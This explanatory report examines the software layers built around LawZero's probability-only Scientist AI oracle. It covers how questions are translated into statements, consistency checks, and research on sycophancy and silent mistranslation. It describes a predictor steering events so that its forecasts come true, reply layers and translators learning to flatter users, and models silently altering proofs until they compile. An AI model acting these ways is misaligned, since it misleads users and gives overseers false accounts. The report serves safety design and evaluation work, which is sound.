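# Chat, summary and agent layers built around an AI that only outputs probabilities

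## What a probability-only oracle is and why it needs software around it

In AI safety research, an oracle is an AI that answers questions and does not act. A probability-only oracle is a narrower kind that takes in a statement and returns the probability that it is true, as a number between 0 and 1, without writing sentences or giving advice.

The most developed proposal of this kind is the Scientist AI, a design from LawZero, the Montreal nonprofit of the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Its central oracle is called the Predictor and written as Q. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives an example in which the input is "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and the output is 0.05. The figure is only illustrative. If Q is well calibrated, about one in twenty of the statements it rates at 0.05 will turn out to be true. But a user of Q alone would get no reasons for the number and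 no related information, such as that snow is more likely.

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, also computes probabilities, but of text. Given the words "It will rain in Montreal on", the model assigns a probability to every word or piece of a word that could come next. "Monday" may get a high probability because people often write it there, but that number is not the chance of rain on Monday. The difference matters most where people often write things that are false. *The Scientist AI*, LawZero's non-technical overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, gives the hypothetical example of an internet full of pages asserting that the Earth is flat. A model that learns to continue such text will assert it too, and each further copy makes the fault worse and harder to repair. If Q works as its designers intend, it would learn from the same pages only that many people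 write this.

### Statements, queries and records

A statement is a sentence that asserts something about the world and is either true or false. The Montreal sentence is a statement. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the design formally, gives "Hello!" and "Red is the best color" as examples of strings that are not statements. Adding context can turn such strings into statements. For example, "Yoshua prefers red to other colours" is either true or false.

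A query is a pair (x, y) that asks how probable statement y is, given context x. If y is the Montreal sentence, x might be "A warm front reaches Montreal on 31 December 2029", and the number ought to rise. In symbols, the Predictor returns Q(y | x), which is its estimate of

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ).

P₀ is the prior, which spreads probability very broadly over possible causal accounts of the world and might, for instance, favour those with short descriptions. Dₙ is the training dataset of n records. Pₙ is the posterior, the result of conditioning the prior on those records. Bengio and colleagues call Q honest when it approximates Pₙ without choosing strategically what to report. Such answers can still be wrong if the data are thin, the prior is bad or there is too little computing power. Q also has no memory, so its output depends only on the current query.

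The training data must be contextualized, which means rewriting raw text so that each record is marked as either a factual observation or a communication act with its source. Fornasiere and colleagues give the example of Ptolemy, who wrote that the Sun revolves around the Earth. That claim is false, but the rewritten record is true because Ptolemy did write it.

Factual syntax marks a statement as being about the world itself. The verified facts written this way are direct measurements, the output of programs that someone has run, and proven results. LawZero's example is the average temperature in Zagreb in 2024, 55.9°F. Nearly everything else becomes a communication act, a record that someone said something, whether or not what they said is true. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, it is true that the Flat Earth Society's FAQ stated in 2025 that the Earth constantly accelerates upward,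 even though the claim itself is false.

Factual syntax is also used for hypotheses. Whenever a record shows someone claiming X, the training procedure must also add the unobserved statement "X is true", and Q must give it a probability that helps explain who said what. The designers hope this will produce estimates about the world from records of what people say. The form of a query therefore matters a great deal. For example, "Ana's business plan will make a profit within two years" might get 0.1, while "Ana's friends told her that the plan was excellent" might get 0.9, and both numbers could be right. Bengio and colleagues argue that an accurate Q would retain enough information to recover ordinary next-word predictions, through statements built for the purpose. Software built around Q could therefore still use it to imitate human talk.

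### Consequence-invariance

The remaining definition, consequence-invariance, requires that training never reward the Predictor for what its answers bring about in the world. LawZero illustrates the danger with a footballer on Brazil's World Cup team who wants to forecast correctly, predicts a defeat and then throws the game. A training process that scored Q on whether its released forecasts came true would reward the same trick. Bengio and colleagues also forbid developers from choosing between saved versions of the Predictor based on those versions' errors after deployment. Q may still forecast the effects of its own answers when queried about them. Later training runs may include events that happened after a release, but only as ordinary records in a larger dataset.

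The formal version relies on symmetry. Let σ be any relabelling of possible futures that leaves the past unchanged and preserves the prior probabilities, and let σQ be the Predictor Q with that relabelling applied to its queries. The training objective J must satisfy J(Q) = J(σQ), so that a Predictor gains no training advantage by favouring one future over another that is equivalent under the prior.

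A toy case in the paper shows what this excludes. A number z starts at 0 and moves one unit left or right at each step, and the released forecast shifts the odds of each move. A predictor could steer z towards +10 by forecasting "right" whenever z is below 10 and "left" whenever it is above. The mirror image of this predictor would steer z towards −10. Let b(z) be the forecast probability of a move to the right, minus one half. A mirror-symmetric predictor must have b(−z) = −b(z). The rule that steers towards +10 breaks this condition, but a rule that steers towards 0 satisfies it because 0 is its own mirror image.

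The protection therefore depends on the availability of suitable symmetries. Bengio and colleagues call this a critical caveat but do not analyse it. They impose the requirement on the training process rather than on each Predictor produced during training, because a half-trained Predictor will make lopsided errors. They also concede that the property is difficult to test from outside.

### Why the designers expect no flattery from the core

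Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of what is true or good for them. Persuasion is broader, and here it means choosing an output for its effect on what someone believes or does. It can be unpleasant to hear, as when a salesman picks the most frightening forecast to sell insurance, and it can consist entirely of true statements.

The designers trace sycophancy in present chatbots to two stages of training. Language models first learn to imitate human writing, which contains plenty of flattery, and developers then reward them for answers that human raters like. In the Scientist AI, a flattering remark enters the data as a communication act, which Q explains rather than continues, and raters' approval is not part of the score. LawZero concludes that the Predictor "never has any incentive" to produce what people want to hear. The formal paper is more guarded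 than LawZero's essay about this argument, which assumes that the contextualizer rarely makes errors, that the best explanations of what people say run mostly through facts about the world, and that "X is true", in factual syntax, ends up meaning that X is true rather than that respectable sources assert X. Bengio and colleagues treat the last two assumptions as premises for experiments to check. If the assumption about meaning failed, Q could present common opinion as fact, which would be a sort of flattery of the majority.

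### What exists so far

*Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, studies oracles. It belongs to a line of work that Bengio and colleagues describe as trying to contain a superintelligence that is already fully formed. The Scientist AI approach instead contains the training process, so that the AI is unlikely to form preferences at all.

Bengio and twelve co-authors proposed the Scientist AI in 2025, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. The formal safety paper followed in July 2026, with a theorem that bounds the chance of training a dangerous Predictor. LawZero's announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), describes the paper as a formal case that rests on assumptions and gives no absolute guarantee. By design, the paper states requirements for contextualization but supplies no finished algorithm, and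 it leaves empirical validation and the safety of agentic software built on top of the Predictor to future work. LawZero lists the safety of such software as a direction of its current research.

Experiments are at an early stage, so most claims about Q's behaviour are still claims about its design. Fornasiere and colleagues describe ongoing work to test each component at increasing scales. The design calls for a Predictor that does not start from an existing language model, but Bengio and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning such a model with their objective and contextualized data could give some early evidence. LawZero (2026) announced on 27 July that NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components. On 16 September, Canada and Germany announced funding of up to C$300 million, according to a release from LawZero (2026). According to the most recent source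 on timing, Be Giant's promotional book excerpt *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026), LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

### From the user to the oracle and back

Suppose someone types, "We're having our New Year's Day party in the garden in Montreal in 2030. Rain won't be a problem, right?" The oracle, Q, cannot use this message because it is not a statement and it mixes a question with a hope. Other software has to stand between the person and Q. LawZero calls this software the scaffold. It is ordinary, inspectable code that calls Q and other tools and controls what leaves the system. This report splits the scaffold's work into separate layers and uses its own descriptive names for some of them.

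The question translator turns the user's free text into queries. It has to decide whether "a problem" means any rain at all or more than two millimetres between noon and six, and whether to include snow, which would also spoil a garden party but which the user did not ask about. It also chooses the context x, including whether the user's hope belongs in it. The core makes none of these choices. Fornasiere and colleagues note that their estimator, on its own, lacks the ability to come up with insightful questions or identify meaningless ones.

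The oracle then returns its number, say 0.05. Because Q has no memory, it treats identical queries the same way, regardless of who sends them or what came before. This is a useful protection but awkward for conversation. If the user next asks "And the day after?", some outer layer must have kept the earlier message to write the next query.

The scaffold then decides whether to release a probability. Q cannot decline a query and always gives a number strictly between 0 and 1, so only the scaffold can abstain by releasing no probability, which the paper writes as "noprediction". The scaffold can use the oracle as a guardrail to estimate the harm an answer would cause, and block the answer if that estimate is above a threshold. A forecast of rain would pass. LawZero's example of a blocked answer is the probability that certain steps would produce a deadly toxin.

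The wording layer turns a released number into a reply. It could turn the same 0.05 into "There is a 5% chance of rain", "Rain is unlikely, though one such day in twenty is wet" or "You're all set, enjoy the party!" The first needs only a fixed template. The others need something that can write, most obviously a language model, but an ordinary language model has the training history that the core was meant to avoid.

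Users will often also want reasons, which a probability alone doesn't provide. In the Scientist AI, a component called the Explainer proposes intermediate statements for the Predictor to evaluate, such as "most precipitation in Montreal in early January falls as snow." The system can show these statements to the user as an explanation.

The last layer is action, and the oracle's probabilities alone don't determine what is worth doing. Suppose a tent costs $400 to hire and rain would ruin $5,000 worth of food and equipment. If the probability of rain is 0.05, the expected loss without the tent is 0.05 × $5,000 = $250, so the tent is not worth hiring. If the probability is 0.10, the expected loss is $500, so the tent is worth hiring. The oracle supplies the probability, but a person or other software has to supply the two dollar amounts and the rule for comparing them. An agent that booked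 the tent by itself would need goals in its code, even though Q has none.

Bengio and colleagues define the deployed Predictor as a function that takes a query and returns either a number or "noprediction". The published safety analysis therefore covers neither writing the query nor putting the number into words. They require every selection step in the scaffold around the Predictor to follow explicit, audited criteria. A threshold in code can meet that standard, but it is much less clear how a language model choosing between "unlikely" and "you're all set" could. They also note that a scaffold may call an untrusted agentic model, so the whole system may be agentic even if Q is not. *AI Safety* (2026) likewise treats the Scientist AI as one component, which needs independent verification and operational controls across the rest of the system.

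Suppose a company trained the layer that writes replies on users' thumbs-up ratings, for instance. That layer could learn which phrasings of 0.05 people like best, even while Q kept returning 0.05 and met every requirement in the paper.

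## Turning a free-text question into statements that are true or false

Suppose a user writes, "I'm quitting my job to open a bakery, it'll work out, right?" "Work out" has no fixed meaning, "it" could be the bakery or the user's life in general, and "right?" is a request for agreement. The question translator has to determine what the user is asking before it writes a query, because even a perfectly accurate oracle will return probabilities for statements the user never meant if it receives them.

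The formal Scientist AI paper's rules for what the Predictor accepts imply most of the work that a translator would have to do.

### From message to query

The translator first separates the background in the message from the claim to be evaluated. It puts the plan to quit and open a bakery into the context x, and turns the forecast that the plan will work out into the statement y, to which the oracle assigns a probability. It leaves the request for agreement out of both.

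A message such as "Hello!" contains nothing to judge and needs only a greeting from a fixed template. "Red is the best color" is harder because it can be turned into a true-or-false statement in more than one way. One way is to name the speaker, as Bengio and colleagues do for training data, but that doesn't help someone who is choosing a shop sign and wants to know whether red is best. She needs a claim about the world, such as "More passers-by notice a red sign than a blue one of the same size." In the bakery case, naming the speaker gives "The user said that the bakery would work out." This is certainly true, so the oracle would return a number near 1 even if the bakery were likely to fail.

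Training data and user questions therefore need opposite defaults. Recording unverified text as communication acts is cautious in training, but if the translator treated user questions the same way, users would keep getting probabilities about what people say rather than about what is true.

Next come the details. "It'll work out" has at least two sensible readings:

- **Reading 1, survival:** "The bakery is still trading three years after it opens." The oracle returns 0.55.
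- **Reading 2, salary:** "The bakery pays the user at least her present salary in its third year." The oracle returns 0.20.

These numbers are invented, as are all the others about the bakery.

Both statements are still too loose. "Still trading" could mean that the company remains on the business register or that it sells bread. The translator might use "sold goods to the public in the month of its third anniversary, according to its sales tax return", which specifies the threshold, the date and how to check it. The salary reading needs a figure that the user has not given, and a decision about tax and inflation. If the context x omits that the bakery opens, the oracle's probability will also cover futures in which the user changes her mind. Bengio and colleagues expect y to be short and x to be a list of conditions joined by "and", each of which may contain alternatives joined by "or",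 as in "The bakery opens in 2027, and it is in Montreal or Laval".

Open questions have no truth value at all, so the translator has to propose possible answers and have the oracle rate them.

| What the user types | Candidate statements |
|---|---|
| "Why did the last bakery on this street close?" | "A rent increase was a cause of the closure." "The owner's health was a cause of the closure." "Neither was a cause." |
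| "How do I get enough customers?" | "If the bakery opens at 6 a.m., it will average 150 customers a day in its first year." |
| "What should I do?" | "If she quits now, the bakery will pay her present salary in its third year." "If she first works part-time for a year, it will do so." |

Fornasiere and colleagues use a separate generator to propose the statements. They do not need to trust it, because the estimator judges whatever it proposes. However, the estimator cannot judge a statement that the generator leaves out. If the bakery on the street closed because of a flood, neither named cause will get a high probability, and only the catch-all "neither" will show that something is missing.

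Statements that begin with "if she quits" also need to treat quitting as a choice she makes, rather than as evidence about her circumstances. People who keep a part-time job while starting a bakery may have less money saved, so their success rate may not match this user's chance of success if she keeps hers. Bengio and colleagues write an imposed event as do(...) and propose training the Predictor on statements in that form.

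The translator then writes each statement in factual syntax, and the scaffold checks the returned numbers against one another. If A is the survival statement, P(A) + P(not A) should equal 1, so "not A" should get 0.45. The Predictor's query language includes "not" and "and" as formal operators, so code can build the opposite of a statement. This is safer than asking a language model for an opposite in English, because it might give "the bakery fails" as the opposite of "the bakery is still trading", when the owner could also close a profitable shop and retire.

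### Why the average answers neither reading

A translator that cannot tell which reading the user meant might weight them equally and report

0.5 × 0.55 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.375.

This is the probability that the statement she had in mind is true, if she was equally likely to have meant either one. Across many users, half of whom meant survival and half salary, the figure would be well calibrated, but it would be 0.175 too low for everyone who meant survival and almost double the right figure for everyone who meant salary. Asking the user what she meant would help, but more evidence about bakeries would not.

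If asking is impractical, the system can report the outcomes separately. A bakery that pays its owner a full salary throughout its third year is almost certainly still trading at the end of it, so the 0.55 probability of survival includes nearly all of the 0.20 probability of a full salary. There is a 20% chance that the bakery pays her present salary, a 35% chance that it survives but pays less, and a 45% chance that it has closed. She can find the answer to either question from these figures. A separate problem is that a translator choosing a single reading can favour what the user hopes to hear.

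Bengio and colleagues address ambiguity inside the Predictor with a requirement called semantic coverage. A Predictor has semantic coverage for a family of queries if it does not confidently exclude the intended reading, except where the matter can be settled by deduction from the data. Any remaining ambiguity should appear as uncertainty, not as "a confident misreading".

If the translator passed on "The bakery will work out" unchanged, an answer of 0.375 would be compatible with semantic coverage, but an answer of 0.98 based on the reading "the user will be glad that she tried" would not. Semantic coverage is useful when the query is about harm, because a dangerous reading then raises the estimated risk. It is much less useful for advice, because a single number doesn't show where the uncertainty comes from. An answer of 0.5 could be the average of two readings at 0.95 and 0.05, or the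 probability of a clear statement about a coin toss. So even if the oracle has semantic coverage, the translator still has to deal with ambiguity before it sends the query.

Semantic coverage is also an assumption about what training will produce. Bengio and colleagues base their case for it partly on the competence of existing language models and partly on compression. The compression argument is that a statement in the training data has to fit its paraphrases, translations, consequences and contradictions, and any relevant measurements. A Predictor that gave the statement a nonstandard meaning would explain fewer of those records, and the training objective would penalise it.

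They list several tests for this assumption. Some use minimal pairs, which are queries that differ in a single respect. For example, "The bakery is still trading after three years" and "The user's sister said that the bakery was still trading after three years" should get different probabilities. Paraphrase and translation tests check that the probability stays the same when the wording changes, so a French version of the first statement should also get 0.55. Other tests check entailment and contradiction, or use factual syntax on subjects where the training data held mostly communication acts. Small-business forecasts are probably one of those subjects, because few verified records explain why a particular shop failed.

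The same tests would suit a question translator, but someone would have to build one first. The paper gives requirements but no algorithm, even for contextualization, which handles training text rather than users' messages. Evidence on how well software can translate questions therefore has to come from similar tasks.

### Software that writes precise questions

People who run forecasting tournaments face a similar problem, since they can score a forecast only if everyone agrees afterwards on what happened. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes forecasting questions and later resolves them.

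The system starts from a piece of text such as a news article. A language-model agent with web access proposes up to seven rough questions. Their general meaning is clear, but nobody could settle them objectively; they are about as vague as "It'll work out, right?" Another agent adds dates, thresholds and sources. Other agents then grade each question on quality, ambiguity and whether software could find the answer later, and the system keeps only those with the top grade on all three. One question it kept was whether the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention would report at least 2,000 measles cases for 2025.

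From 2,500 pieces of text, the system produced 14,073 questions and kept 1,499. An expert resolved a random 100 of these by hand and judged that 3 had no valid answer. Bosse and colleagues estimate from this that about 4% of the questions were defective, with a 95% interval from 1% to 8%. The historical rate is about 8% on Metaculus, a forecasting site where people write the questions. The automatic resolver made 4 errors on the same 100 questions. Expert forecasters who rated a separate sample of 149 questions rejected 8% as ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

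These results are good evidence that language models can write precise statements, but weaker evidence that they can write the statement a particular person meant. The system discarded about nine in ten of its candidates, which a chat service cannot do with its users' questions. There was also no user whose meaning had to be preserved, so a refined question still counted as a success if it drifted from the rough one.

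In early trials without web research, the models wrote questions with false premises, such as whether a space mission would happen by the end of 2025 when its operators had already moved it to 2026. A translator could make the same mistake with the bakery query if the user's lease had fallen through. Two of the three defective questions relied on a source that did not publish the necessary figures, and a question about a small shop's accounts could easily have the same problem.

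Bosse and colleagues also tested splitting 500 questions into three to five subquestions each. An agent wrote the subquestions, and the forecasting model received forecasts and research on them before answering the main question. The Brier score, which is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome (lower is better), fell from 0.141 to 0.132. The gain is modest and the intervals overlap. The research on subquestions also took place about two days later, so part of the gain may have come from newer information.

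A question's precision can leak information about its answer. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) reports that when software writes questions from news articles about events that have already occurred, the questions are often so specific that a sensible forecaster would normally answer "no", while one who knew their origin would guess "yes". Each condition a translator adds to "work out" likewise makes "yes" less likely.

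Another approach translates the question into a probabilistic program, which is code that uses random draws to describe how an outcome might happen. For the bakery, it might draw a rent, a number of customers and a profit per loaf, then calculate whether the shop survives. Running it many times gives a probability. Earlier systems needed the user's text to state all the relevant structure. *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (2025) extends the method to cases where a language model must also retrieve background knowledge and select what is relevant. Anyone can inspect the code and see how it defines "survives". However, the language model chooses the variables, and a program without a variable for the owner's health cannot show the bakery closing because she fell ill.

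### Checking whether the numbers fit together

Once the oracle has rated several related statements, the scaffold can check the ratings for contradictions without knowing which statements are true. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) describes ten such checks. For example, paraphrases should get equal probabilities, and a statement should never be more probable than something it implies. The bakery ratings pass the second of these checks, because the salary reading practically implies survival and has a lower probability (0.20, compared with 0.55 for survival).

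Paleka and colleagues measure a violation by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. If a forecaster gives probability p to a statement and q to its negation, the violation is

V = −2 ln(√(p(1−q)) + √((1−p)q)).

When p + q = 1, the bracket equals 1 and V is zero. If an oracle gave 0.55 to both "still trading" and its negation, V would be about 0.01, which is roughly where Paleka and colleagues start to count a failure. The pair 0.89 and 0.01 also misses 1 by 0.10, but its V is about 0.057. The measure is stricter near 0 and 1, where a small error can change the odds by a large factor.

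Current systems vary a lot on even the simplest check, which is whether the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) tested Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe that answers declared questions with probabilities instead of text, which makes it one of the closest existing products to a probability-only oracle. The test used 160 items, each with three mutually exclusive labels, and asked about every label in positive and negative form. Jev's two answers missed a total of 1 by 0.064 on average. For Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight language model running without its reasoning mode, the gap was 0.122 when it wrote its probabilities out and 0.293 when the researchers read them from its first output token. With the second method, the model rejected both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs. Jev's probabilities for the three labels,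 asked about one at a time, added up to 1.14 on average, so a translator that asked Jev separately about three possible causes of a closure might make all of them look somewhat too likely.

In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) ran a harder test with the Scientist AI in mind. It checks whether a model's direct answer matches the one calculated from the possible cases, as the law of total probability requires. Suppose the chance that a rival opens nearby is 0.3, and the bakery's chance of survival is 0.35 with a rival and 0.65 without. The calculated answer is 0.3 × 0.35 + 0.7 × 0.65 = 0.56, only 0.01 above the direct answer of 0.55. Potash asked seven language models for such probabilities in separate calls, about situations where they had to infer a hidden factor from evidence.

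GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were off by less than 2 percentage points on average. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had substantial inconsistencies that persisted when Potash reworded the questions. Rewording also revealed a difference between GLM 5.3 and Gemini, which had the same average gap and varied about as much with the wording. GLM's gaps mostly scattered around zero, so averaging several answers would reduce them, while Gemini's scattered around other values, so asking again would not remove them. In all seven models, larger gaps went with larger errors against the known truth.

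A failed check therefore shows that something is wrong, but not which number to change. In Gemini's inconsistent answers the direct estimate was usually the worse one, while in Haiku's it was the estimate built from cases. Paleka and colleagues tried adjusting forecasts to satisfy particular checks. The forecasts improved on those checks but not on others, and became no more accurate. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) gives an example in which a forecaster assigns 0.40 to one election outcome and 0.50 to another that implies it. At least one number must be wrong, but moving them closer together may make the better one less accurate, so the paper proposes also using the evidence and reasoning behind each forecast.

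Training might do more to make the probabilities coherent. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) reviews several studies in which training made language models' probabilities more coherent, including one that used reinforcement learning on forecasting outcomes. A Scientist AI developer would have to be careful with reinforcement learning of this kind, since scoring forecasts after their release would break consequence-invariance. The Scientist AI's own training objective penalises inconsistent probabilities directly. However, because the Predictor sees one query at a time and has no memory, it can only be coherent if its answers agree across independent conversations. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) distinguishes this from the weaker property of coherence within a single chat.

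None of these checks can catch a mistranslation. If the user meant salary and the translator wrote survival, probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 still add up to 1.

### Translations that are valid but change the meaning

The best measurements of this fault come from mathematics, where researchers use AI to translate ordinary text into Lean, a language in which a computer can check statements and proofs. Lean compiles any well-formed statement, even if it isn't the one the mathematician meant.

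*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives three Lean versions of the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. All three compile, but only one is right. The second is false because it omits the condition that the set is non-empty. The third is trivially true because it swaps the order of "for every" and "there exists". In a pilot study on graduate-level analysis, 19% of one system's translations changed the meaning in some way. A trivially true translation would be especially misleading in a chat system. If a question about whether a bakery will stay open were translated as "The bakery will stay open until it closes", the correct probability would be 1, and the user could wrongly conclude that the bakery is safe from closure.

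Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, measured how often Lean translations compile but misstate the original, using 227 statements from university textbooks. Their agent, built on GPT-5.2 with search tools and compiler feedback, produced Lean that compiled for 87.2% of the statements, but two language-model judges accepted only 57.7% as faithful. Human reviewers checked all the rejections and confirmed that most were real errors, affecting 23.8% of the statements. One error was in a theorem about a set of matrices that contains the inverse of each of its members. Lean's mathematical library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as zero, so the translation also covered the set containing only the zero matrix, for which the theorem is false.

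Compiler feedback was the most powerful tool, but it also caused the most problems. On average it raised the share of statements that compiled by 49.3 percentage points, but 22.1 of those points were statements that failed the test of meaning, because the agent kept revising until Lean accepted something. A question translator could fail in the same way if it rewrote each message until a validity checker passed it. "The user said that the bakery would work out" would pass, even though it is about what the user said rather than whether the bakery will work out.

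Newer models do far better. Without any tools, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 produced translations that compiled for 94.3% and 96.0% of the statements, and a GPT-5.2 judge accepted 83.3% from each. That figure understates their accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues had Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol review the 54 rejections, only 4 turned out to be translation errors, and most of the rest were the judge's mistakes. However, Opus was reviewing some of its own work, and nobody audited the accepted translations, so the true error rate could be higher. Both models may also have seen the textbooks in training, since they are public. Still, for carefully written mathematics, mistranslation no longer looks like a major obstacle.

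Users' questions are not carefully written, and the evidence on translating such text is less encouraging. The system in *LeanSide* (2026) translates students' proof steps into Lean as they work. Experts found unfaithful translations in 18 of 1,038 correct steps but in 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In some cases, the software corrected a student's mistake without saying so to make the step compile, despite instructions to preserve it. In others, it turned vague or ambiguous steps into stronger claims than the student had intended. Both faults would matter for the bakery. The user's message is vague, so a translator might overstate her claim, and if she were mistaken about her rent, it might correct the figure without telling her.

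Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show the same silent repair in a current model. They gave ChatGPT a true theorem with a proof that factored a polynomial wrongly, and asked for that proof in Lean. ChatGPT returned a correct proof with the right factors. They also compared OpenAI's written proof about the Navier-Stokes equations of fluid flow with its Lean version. One estimate uses four extra derivatives in the written proof and five in the Lean code. The Lean proof establishes the theorem but does not certify every argument in the written proof.

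Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving ambiguity in mathematical text is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding whether any given program will ever stop. No algorithm can solve the halting problem, so if they are right, no translator can interpret every such text correctly. This worst-case result does not rule out a translator that works well on ordinary questions and refers uncertain cases to the user.

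### Questions about values

Asking for clarification will not always produce a statement with an agreed truth value. Suppose the user continues, "Is it wrong to quit when my family depends on my wages?" Some philosophers hold that moral sentences are true or false like any others, while non-cognitivists hold that they express attitudes and are neither. Bengio and colleagues consider the objection that contextualization must take a side in this dispute.

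They reply that it need not, because the training data can record that someone said "torture is wrong". Everyone can agree that the person either said it or did not, whatever they think about the status of the claim. Even if moral claims do have truth values, Bengio and colleagues do not promise convergence to the moral truth. They limit their accuracy argument to claims that are determinately true or false.

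The reply works for records of what people said, but training must also add a matching hypothesis for every claim that someone asserts. Developers can leave out the hypothesis for "Red is the best color", which they classify as a preference, but they have to decide whether to add one for "torture is wrong". If they add it, the Predictor will assign the moral claim a probability with no guarantee behind it. If they leave it out, they are treating the sentence as the non-cognitivists would.

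The user's question also needs an answer about her own situation, which a record of other people's opinions does not provide. The translator could offer a statement that a survey could settle, such as "Most adults in her country would call it wrong", one about consequences, such as "Her family will miss a rent payment within a year of her quitting", or one that applies a stated principle, such as "Quitting would break a promise that she made to her partner." LawZero notes that the Predictor can estimate whether an action is likely to violate a particular moral principle without caring about that principle, but somebody still has to supply the principle. If the translator silently replaced "wrong" with "unpopular", it would get a good probability for a question the user did not ask, so it should show her the statement it used and let her choose another.

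## How the choice of statement and premises can favour the user's view

A user who types "I'm quitting my job to open a bakery, it'll work out, right?" is hoping for a yes. A question translator can give her something close to a yes without changing any of the oracle's probabilities, because it chooses which statement the oracle evaluates and which premises it is given. If the translator is a language model trained on users' approval, it has probably learned to make these choices in the user's favour.

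### Choosing the reading with the higher number

The oracle gives a probability of 0.55 for the first reading of "work out", that the bakery survives, and 0.20 for the second, that it matches her present salary. If the translator sends only the survival statement, she is told that her plan will more likely than not work out. If it sends only the salary statement, she is told that the odds are four to one against her. A calibration test on the oracle would not reveal a problem in either case, since about 55% of bakeries rated 0.55 would still be trading.

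The translator could write ten readings, query them all and pass on the highest number, without having to guess which would score best. If the oracle were perfect, that number would still be right for the reading it came from. But a real oracle makes errors, and picking the highest of ten numbers favours readings that the oracle has overrated, so the number passed on would tend to be too high even for its own reading.

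In the bakery message, the announced decision ("I'm quitting my job") and the tag "right?" could both push a language model towards the reading that pleases the user. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, tested cues like these on 106 models, using 20 personal decisions between two defensible options, such as what to name a cat. The models could reply only yes or no. When the user wrote "I've settled on Luna" before asking whether it was the better choice, agreement rose by 24 percentage points on average, and rose in 105 of the 106 models.

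Adding "right?" unexpectedly lowered agreement. "Luna is the better choice, right?" drew 41% agreement, compared with 48% for the plain question and 68% for the same sentence ending in "maybe?". Agreement fell sharply in many recent models, by 28 points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 39 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Parikh argues that this drop doesn't show good judgment, because the models that resisted the tag still went along with the same preference when the user stated it without one. A developer who tested a translator only on messages ending in "right?" could therefore wrongly conclude that it was free of sycophancy.

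### Entering the user's claims as facts

Suppose she adds, "My landlord will keep the rent low." The oracle treats the context x as true when it estimates the probability of y. It therefore makes a large difference whether the translator writes "The landlord will keep the rent low" or "The user said that the landlord will keep the rent low" in x, because only the first makes the oracle treat her prediction as true.

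Let y be the salary statement. Suppose its probability is 0.35 if the rent stays low and 0.05 if it doesn't. Suppose also that, given what she said, there is an even chance that the rent will stay low, and that her remark reveals nothing else about the bakery. If the translator records the claim as something she said, the oracle returns

0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.20.

If the translator enters the claim as a fact, the oracle returns 0.35. Each answer is correct for the query the translator sent, but the second makes her prospects look almost twice as good.

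More generally, let r be the probability that her claim is true, given that she made it. Entering it as a fact overstates her chances by

0.35 − [0.35r + 0.05(1 − r)] = 0.30(1 − r),

which is the probability that the claim is false multiplied by the difference the claim makes. If r is 0.9, the overstatement is only 0.03. If r is 0.2, it is 0.24, so the least plausible claims inflate the answer most. Several claims together make this worse. Three independent claims with even odds will all be true only one time in eight, but if the translator enters all three as facts, the oracle will describe only that one case.

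A user who asks "If my landlord keeps the rent low, will the bakery match my salary?" should get 0.35, with the "if" repeated in the reply. But when a user asserts that her landlord will keep the rent low, it is a mistake to turn that claim into a supposition without telling her.

Deleting the claim would also be a mistake. She may have talked to her landlord, so her remark is some evidence about the rent. If the chance of a low rent were 0.3 without her remark, leaving it out would give 0.3 × 0.35 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.14. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) describes factual sycophancy in language models as the error of giving a user's assertion more weight than it deserves as evidence. It warns that reducing sycophancy may also make models less responsive to context in general.

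Models can give far too much weight to a user's assertions. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2026) tested 14 open-weight models on about 42,000 short factual questions, with and without a user's opinion. The most harmful wording was "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" When X was wrong, accuracy fell from about 0.57 to 0.28. Attributing the wrong answer to an expert in the field lowered accuracy by 0.16. Larger models adopted fewer wrong opinions, but all 14 did worse with a wrong opinion than with the question alone.

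Accuracy differed by at most 0.02 between users who claimed expertise in the subject and users who disclaimed it. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) also found that claimed expertise had little effect, although "I believe" swayed models more than "They believe". A translator that behaved this way would give roughly as much weight to a user's guess about her rent as to a property lawyer's opinion of her own lease.

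Users can also build a claim into a question, as in "How much will I save now that my landlord is keeping the rent low?" Linguists call this a presupposition. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) took about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge and wrote queries about each one at five levels of presupposition strength. The table shows how often three of the models, with reasoning on, correctly disagreed with false claims.

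| Wording of the query | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-5 Mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral question | 78.8% | 79.2% | 84.0% |
| Tentative belief | 68.7% | 71.1% | 79.2% |
| Claim presented as established | 63.4% | 66.7% | 76.4% |
| Request for a supporting article | 50.2% | 61.4% | 70.3% |
| Demand for a supporting report | 29.6% | 63.3% | 58.8% |

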